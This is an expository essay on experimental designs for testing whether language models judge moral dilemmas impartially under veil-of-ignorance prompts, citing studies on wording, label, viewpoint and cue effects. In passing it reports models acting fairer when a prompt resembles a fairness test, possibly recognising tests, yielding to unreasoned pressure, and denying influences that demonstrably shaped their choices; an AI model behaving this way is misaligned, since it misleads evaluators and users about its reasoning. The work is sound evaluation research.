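Once someone has decided which facts should count in a dilemma, they can define impartial reasoning by behaviour. A model reasons impartially if its verdict depends on who is affected and how, and stays the same when irrelevant details change. In the drug case, the answer shouldn't depend on whether the patient who needs the whole supply is David or Erin, on which patient comes first in the prompt, or on whether the permitted replies are "one" and "five" or "A" and "B". If David and Erin trade places, the model should recommend for Erin whatever it recommended for David.

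Besides staying stable across wordings, the verdict must change when a relevant fact changes, because a model that always replied "five" would also be stable. For example, if the five patients would recover without the drug, the doctor should give it to the sixth, and a model that still replies "five" isn't basing its verdict on what happens to the patients.

This definition leaves the choice of moral theory open, since a coin toss can satisfy it as well as the greater-good choice.

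### Acting from a principle

Rawls distinguished between acting from principles of justice and merely acting in accordance with them. Someone who respects religious freedom only while his own church is weak acts in accordance with the principle, and will drop it when his church gains power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply the distinction to AI systems in arguing that a system without feelings could in principle count as a person in Rawls's political sense. They argue that acting from a principle doesn't require an inner life, because Rawls needed his citizens to be reliable. On their reading, an agent acts from a principle if it would keep to it in all circumstances, including when breaking it would benefit the agent.

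Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing whether a system reasons impartially by putting it in the majority and then in the minority in a democratic decision, and checking whether it applies the same principles both times. In the drug case, the model would be one of the five in some runs and the sixth patient in others. Nobody can rerun a person's decision this way, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree with Kant that people can't be certain even of their own motives. They don't think any current system has the full capacity Rawls described, and they note that a model might recognise a test and behave differently.

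When testing a veil prompt, the circumstances to vary include the prompt's own wording. A model that judges fairly only when the prompt contains the word "fair" is acting in accordance with a principle but not reasoning from it. No set of tests can cover every circumstance, but each rival explanation of a verdict shift predicts a particular failure that an experimenter can look for.

### Wording, labels and order

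A veil prompt usually changes a question's wording as well as what the chooser knows. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* shows how much wording can matter by comparing four versions of a trolley prompt. The original named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" The variants reversed the order of "Yes or No", described the case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" in 100 runs.

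| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Case described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies to the original prompt, so it did not switch from opposing the greater good to supporting it. Reversing "Yes or No" made little difference, but describing the case or asking about permissibility got it to answer. The paper attributes the refusals to the request for advice, which may trigger safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, since the described version apparently still asked "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o said "yes" every time. A veil prompt that changed "Should I?" to "What would you want the doctor to do?" might accidentally have the same effect, replacing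 refusals with answers. The greater-good rate would then rise without any change of moral view.

Some rewordings also change the moral question. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o-mini answered in favor of pushing in 92% of runs when the question was whether it was permissible, and in at most 7% under the other wordings. A person could consistently think an act is permissible and still not advise it. The veiled and unveiled prompts should therefore end with exactly the same question.

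Relabelling the options can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study of models' choices about self-driving cars with failed brakes. The earlier study had labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the models' decisions changed and often reversed. Swapping the labels between the outcomes also made a notable difference.

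A preference for a label can pass for a moral preference when scenarios do not divide the groups of people evenly between the labels. Oh and Demberg found this flaw in the earlier scenarios. Suppose a model picks "Case 1" 60% of the time without reading further, and "Case 1" happens to spare the young in 70% of the scenarios. The model will spare the young in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of its answers, and will seem to have a slight preference for youth. When Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios, several apparent preferences disappeared, and some models were choosing more or less at random on those dimensions.

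The most closely examined model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, is small and dates from 2023. The same models did well on scenarios without a dilemma, regardless of how the prompt presented them, so the instability arose with hard choices, which are also the kind a veil experiment has to use.

An experimenter can control for order and labels by running every combination both with and without the veil. It's harder to control for changes in the model's behavior over time. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* reports sending GPT-4o the same prompt on 5 March and 14 March 2026, with the same model version and settings. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. The cause might be a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, but the paper could not establish this. If someone had run the control condition on the first date and the veil condition on the second, they would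 have found a 16-point shift in verdicts that had nothing to do with the veil. Alternating the conditions within one session avoids this problem.

### Viewpoint and the order of reasons

Telling a model "You will be one of these six patients" also changes its role from observer to participant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured how often such changes reverse a verdict, using 2,939 Reddit disputes and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote each dispute. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

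Trivial edits, such as altering the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of disputes, the verdict was stable under trivial edits but not under a change of viewpoint, so testing with trivial edits alone would miss this instability. Reversals were most common in ambiguous disputes, especially those where the model had blamed nobody.

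Viewpoint may not explain all of the 24.3%. The rewrites also removed the forum's characteristic language, and one of the two versions stayed in the first person. A model that had learned how Reddit users usually vote might change its verdict because the text no longer looked like a Reddit post.

An experimenter who controls for viewpoint by telling the model which patient it will be needs to report the results for each position separately. A purely self-interested model would choose to save the five whenever it was one of them, so it would make the greater-good choice in five of the six positions, or 83% of the time. That average might look like concern for the majority, but the results from the sixth position would reveal the self-interest, because there the model would save itself over the five.

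The form of the reply has a larger effect than viewpoint. The same study compared three versions of the prompt. One asked for the explanation first, another moved the instructions into the system prompt, and the third gave the models the dispute with no instructions. The two structured versions agreed on only 67.6% of cases, and all three agreed on 35.7%. The lower figure is partly due to the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five categories, a problem that did not affect the structured versions. Two human annotators agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time. If a veil prompt leads a model to work through the odds before it answers, while the control prompt gets an immediate verdict, that difference in order could account for the whole shift in verdicts, so both prompts should ask for reasoning at the same point, or neither should ask for it.

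### Following the direction of the prompt

A model may also give an answer because the prompt seems to favour it. The usual way to detect this is to test prompts that favour each answer. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a sentence claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them. The sentence sometimes favoured the benchmark's answer and sometimes the other one.

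On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers under misleading pressure. On moral questions, the rates were almost identical, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

Their baseline makes that conclusion doubtful. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and GPT-4o did no better than the others. If a model's first answers bear no relation to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of the same answers. Pressure against either sample should succeed equally often, whether or not the model is sensitive to good reasons. The study does show that a strong claim about other people's opinions reversed more than a third of moral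 answers on average. The effect varied widely by model, with GPT-4o abandoning 13% of its right answers and GPT-4o-mini 68%.

Kim and Flanigan also tried two remedies. Asking models to reason step by step made them yield more to pressure in both directions, while telling them to judge independently of what others think made them yield less in both. A veil prompt that includes a phrase such as "think for yourself" could therefore change how readily a model yields without making it better at judging when to yield.

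*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on newer models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. Each choice came in three versions: without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. A cue might be a survey result, the user's preference, or the remark that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour one group.

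These cues moved the choice by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the plain prompt was repeated. In one extreme case, on a test of stereotypes about age, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. Adding the remark about a thoughtful assistant changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the remark named. A veil prompt could act as a similar cue if the model has learned that thoughtful people behind a veil save the five.

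A model that divides its answers equally without a cue may still be easier to move in one direction than the other. Blandfort and colleagues found this in 44% of the evenly balanced conditions in the triage task. A rise in greater-good choices from 50% to 60% under a veil prompt could therefore mean only that the model was easier to move towards the five than towards the one. Cues can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Among the statistically significant effects in the triage task, 17.7% went against the cue, and for GPT-5.2 without reasoning the figure was 75%. A fall in greater-good choices after a veil prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model resisted the wording, since the fall may itself be a reaction to the wording.

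A veil prompt has no obvious opposite, but a prompt with unequal odds comes close. Giving the chooser a 90% chance of being the sixth patient uses almost the same words as the equal-chance veil, but self-interest favours the opposite choice. If the greater-good rate rises equally under both prompts, the model is responding to something they share, such as the mention of chance or of being a patient.

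These controls are still needed when models reason before answering. In the audits by Blandfort and colleagues, models that reasoned were less influenced by emotional appeals and the user's preferences, but much more influenced by examples of earlier choices. If an experimenter adds a worked example of veil reasoning to explain the task, the model may copy the choice in the example.

### Inaction and "no"

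In many dilemmas, the question is whether someone should act, and "yes" is the greater-good answer. A model might then appear to reject the greater good merely because it prefers inaction or the word "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for both preferences in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 people and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" to logically equivalent questions.

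Both biases persisted with reworded dilemmas and with everyday cases from Reddit. In the Reddit cases, the researchers asked whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

The last of the four experiments compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot was strongly biased towards inaction and answering "no", but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, were not. This suggests that post-training for chat is a source of the biases, at least in this family of models.

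A veil prompt could change a model's verdict by weakening a bias towards "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should she push him?" in 30% of runs and to "Should she refrain from pushing him?" in 50%. Without a bias, the two figures would add up to 100%. They fall 20 points short, so if the bias affects both questions equally, it lowers each figure by 10 points, and the model's underlying support for pushing is 40%. If a veil prompt then raises the figures to 40% and 60%, support for pushing appears to have risen by 10 points when measured by the first question alone. But the two figures now add up to 100%, so the underlying support is still 40% and only the bias has changed.

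Asking the question both ways removes this bias but leaves the one towards inaction. To control for that, the experimenter needs some cases in which doing nothing saves more people. If the veil increases concern for everyone affected, the model should choose to act more often when acting saves more people, and less often when doing nothing does.

### Famous words and recognisable tests

A prompt that mentions "Rawls", a "veil of ignorance" or a "fair" decision may lead a model to repeat what philosophers and students usually write after such words. No study appears to have compared veil prompts with and without these words. The closest evidence comes from prompts that name a famous dilemma instead of describing it.

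In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, o3-mini approved of pushing the man off the footbridge in 2% of runs when the prompt only named the dilemma, and in 71% when the prompt described it. For o3, the figure rose from 5% to 43%. Much of the change came from refusals, which fell from 86% to zero for o3-mini. But even when o3-mini did answer the named version, it said "no" six times as often as "yes". Naming the case may have led the model to recall the usual verdict on it, or that the subject is sensitive. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that naming a famous dilemma and describing it can produce different answers.

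*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested whether models behave more fairly when a prompt looks like a test of fairness. It used 100 everyday dilemmas in which one option was better for a certain person. One version of each dilemma stated the person's gender and race. Another hid the same facts in a logic puzzle, with clues such as "A and B have the same gender". A third, the baseline, left them out. Of the 13 models in the main analysis, 12 solved more than 93% of the hardest puzzles.

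The researchers counted how often each model switched away from a baseline answer that helped the person. This happened 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the stated label, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The difference remained when the researchers counted only the puzzles the models solved correctly. They call this pattern performative compliance, meaning that a model is fairer when the presentation resembles a fairness test.

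The baseline contained no puzzle, so solving one may itself have made some models less generous to the person in the dilemma. These models became less generous to every group, including men and white people, which fits this explanation. A model with a hidden prejudice would be expected to become less generous only to some groups. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B, however, treated people better after the puzzle. Repeating the test with a neutral puzzle, such as one about the colours of four coats, would show how much solving a puzzle affects the results.

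An experimenter could separate the effect of the veil's wording from the effect of its uncertainty by using four prompts. The first would have both. The second would keep the uncertainty but drop the wording: "When the doctor has decided, a computer will pick one of these six patients at random, and you will take that patient's place." The third would announce a decision behind Rawls's veil of ignorance but then remove the uncertainty by telling the model that it is David. The fourth would have neither. If the model's decision shifts in the first and third prompts, it is responding to the vocabulary. If the decision shifts in the first and second, the uncertainty affects it even when nothing in the prompt mentions philosophy.

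The third prompt contradicts itself, and a model might try to comply by pretending not to be David. Models told to disregard a fact often answer differently than they do when the fact is absent, so a changed answer to this prompt would be hard to interpret on its own. A safer version would mention Rawls in an irrelevant sentence, such as one that puts a copy of his book on the doctor's desk.

### What the written reasoning can show

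A model's explanation of its choice cannot replace these controls, because the same model produces it in response to the same prompt. If the model writes that it chose the five because it could have been any of the patients, it may only be repeating a reason the prompt supplied.

Blandfort and colleagues compared what models reported about a cue with the cue's actual effect. After each choice, they sent a second message asking whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and, if so, whether it had succeeded. They then examined cases where the cue had backfired, significantly moving choices in the direction opposite to the one intended. In 78% of these trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. DeepSeek was an exception, acknowledging the opposite effect in 92% of its few backfires on the triage task.

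The 78% figure does not mean that 78% of the explanations were false. Suppose a cue favouring the young lowers the rate of saving them from 50% to 30%. In 100 runs, 70 answers now favour the old, but about 50 of them would have done so without the cue. A denial could be accurate in those 50 cases and wrong in the other 20, and nobody could tell from a single run whether its denial was accurate. Across all runs, however, denials were far too common for all of them to be accurate.

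The size of the effect determines how many denials are too many. In this example, up to 71% of them could be accurate. If the cue had lowered the rate to 5%, only about 50 of the 95 answers favouring the old could have been the same without it, so a model that always denied any influence would be wrong about almost half of them.

If a veil prompt raises the greater-good rate from 40% to 60%, about two-thirds of the greater-good answers given with the prompt would probably have been the same without it, even if every one of them mentions the chance of being any patient. Counting such mentions also involves some error. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, a second model labelled the reasons, and its labels matched those of human annotators well but not perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.82 (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels).

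Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can also alter its representation of a premise and observe whether its conclusion changes, as in experiments that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite. The same method might show whether the odds of being each patient contribute to the model's verdict on a veil prompt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite studies in which a model's written reasoning did not always cause the answer that followed it.

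### Steady answers and sound ones

A model can also become more consistent without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned moral theory, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped that better arguments would lead to better judgements.

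The table compares the model before and after training on tests it had not seen.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was half as likely to change its verdict when the options swapped places, but it still sided with whoever was telling the story, and it did slightly worse on fable comprehension. It also used "must" and "should" far more often and gave fewer reasons with "because", so readers might mistake its firmer wording for conviction.

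The researchers also got steadier answers without training by putting four examples in the prompt. Even arbitrary examples reduced order reversals to 4.3%. A veil prompt might likewise steady a model's answers just by making the prompt longer or more formal, so greater consistency is evidence of impartiality only if the verdicts also respond to the facts that matter.

### Prompts for a controlled test

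A single experiment can include all the controls. The wordings below use the drug case because it is familiar, but a real experiment would need a dilemma that the model doesn't always answer the same way.

| Prompt | Words added to the case |
|---|---|
| No veil | None |
| Equal-chance veil | "You will be one of these six patients, with the same chance of being each." |
| Matched wording | "A visitor will meet one of these six patients, with the same chance of meeting each." |
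| Unequal odds | "You will be one of these six patients, with a 90% chance of being the one who needs everything and a 2% chance of being each of the others." |

The matched wording keeps the length, the six patients and the equal chance, but the chance no longer applies to the model's own position. All four prompts end with the same question about what the doctor ought to do. The experimenter also runs each prompt with the names, labels and order changed, and again with the added fact that the five will recover without the drug.

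Three hypotheses predict different results. The first is that the model weighs everyone's interests equally because it is uncertain about its position. The second is that it works out which choice gives it the best chance of survival. The third is that it responds to the prompt's wording.

| Comparison | Impartial judgement | Self-interest | Response to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-chance veil against no veil | More greater-good choices | More greater-good choices | More greater-good choices |
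| Matched wording against no veil | Little change | Little change | Rises about as much as with the veil |
| Unequal odds against no veil | No fall | Steep fall | Rises about as much as with the veil |
| Names, labels or order changed | No change | No change | May change |
| The five recover without the drug | Drug goes to the sixth patient | Drug goes to the sixth patient | May still go to the five |

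A simple before-and-after experiment measures only the first row, which cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. The third row distinguishes impartial judgement from self-interest, because only a self-interested chooser has a reason to abandon the five when the odds change. The causes may also be mixed, in which case the rates would fall between the predictions.

The first hypothesis predicts a rise only if the model had some partiality to begin with.

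### Invented groups and reversed status

Changing the patients' names removes some associations, but a dilemma about rich and poor or Black and white people still brings in political arguments that are common in the model's training data. Neuman proposes replacing such groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and describing each by its size, income, health and exposure to risk. The experimenter then attaches familiar labels to the same facts, so any change in the verdict comes from the labels. Neuman says choices should respond to what the veil hides, "not merely to the word 'fairness'".

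Invented groups also make it possible to vary the odds more subtly. Suppose a health service must choose between two policies for an epidemic, with these survival rates:

| Group | Share of population | Survival under policy 1 | Survival under policy 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Orins | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Belans | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Taves | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A chooser who is equally likely to be any *person* has a 75% chance of surviving under policy 1 and 69% under policy 2. If the chooser is instead equally likely to belong to any *group*, the chances are 60% and 65%. Neuman's distinction between equal and population-weighted chances matters only if the equal chances apply to groups, because an equal chance of being each person already weights the groups by population.

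A self-interested chooser should switch from policy 1 to policy 2 when the prompt makes them equally likely to be in each group instead of equally likely to be each person. Their attitude to risk can't affect this, since the only outcomes are living and dying. Someone who applies maximin to the groups picks policy 2 in both cases, while an impartial spectator who wants to save the most people picks policy 1 in both. A model that always picks policy 2 might be following maximin, or it might associate veils with helping a minority. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would have to give the largest group the lowest survival rate and see whether the model still favours the policy that raises that rate. Making the Orins the worst-off group would not be enough if they also became the smallest group.

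Neuman's other test describes a society in which the group that once dominated is now the worst off, and the group it once excluded controls most of the resources. A model applying the difference principle should favour the policy that helps the formerly dominant group, while a model repeating learned sympathies would favour the formerly excluded one. Past injustice can be a reason for compensation, and Neuman wants models to consider historical barriers that still affect people's opportunities, so the prompt should state that the old exclusion no longer affects anyone's prospects. Even then, a model that favoured the formerly excluded group might be applying a principle of historical repair, so its verdict would be clearer evidence that it isn't using Rawlsian reasoning than that it isn't impartial.

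### An invented result

In an invented example, a model makes the greater-good choice in 40% of runs without a veil, 60% with the equal-chance veil, and 58% with the matched wording. An experimenter who ran only the first two conditions would report a verdict shift of 20 points. The matched wording produces 18 of those points without making the model uncertain about its position, so only 2 points are due to the uncertainty.

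With 200 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 58% is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +12 points. The uncertainty may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed more than half of the original shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the experimenter would need about 9,500 runs in each condition. The 18-point effect of the matched wording is much clearer, at more than three and a half standard errors from zero.

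These calculations assume independent runs. Two hundred runs of one dilemma can measure the model's response to that dilemma precisely but provide little information about others. Spreading the runs over 20 dilemmas, with ten runs each, doesn't make them independent, because answers to the same dilemma tend to agree. If the correlation between those answers is 0.3, the 200 runs provide about as much information on the model's overall rate as 54 independent runs. Using the same 20 dilemmas in every condition recovers some of the lost precision, because the experimenter can then compare conditions within each dilemma.

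The 18-point increase may occur because "the same chance of meeting each" reminds the model that every patient matters equally, which is a moral consideration even though it involves no veil. A second matched sentence could leave out equality: "A visitor will meet these six patients this afternoon, once the doctor has finished the morning round." If that sentence also raises the rate to 58%, the model is probably reacting to the extra text. If the rate stays at 40%, the mention of equal chances made the difference, and the experimenter has found a way to influence the verdict without requiring the model to imagine being anyone.

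If the matched wording had produced 42% instead of 58%, uncertainty would account for 18 of the 20 points, and the unequal odds would become the important comparison. A rate of 15% under those odds would suggest that the model was protecting itself in both veil conditions. A rate of 40% or more would be hard to explain by self-interest and would be the best evidence for impartial judgement this design could provide.
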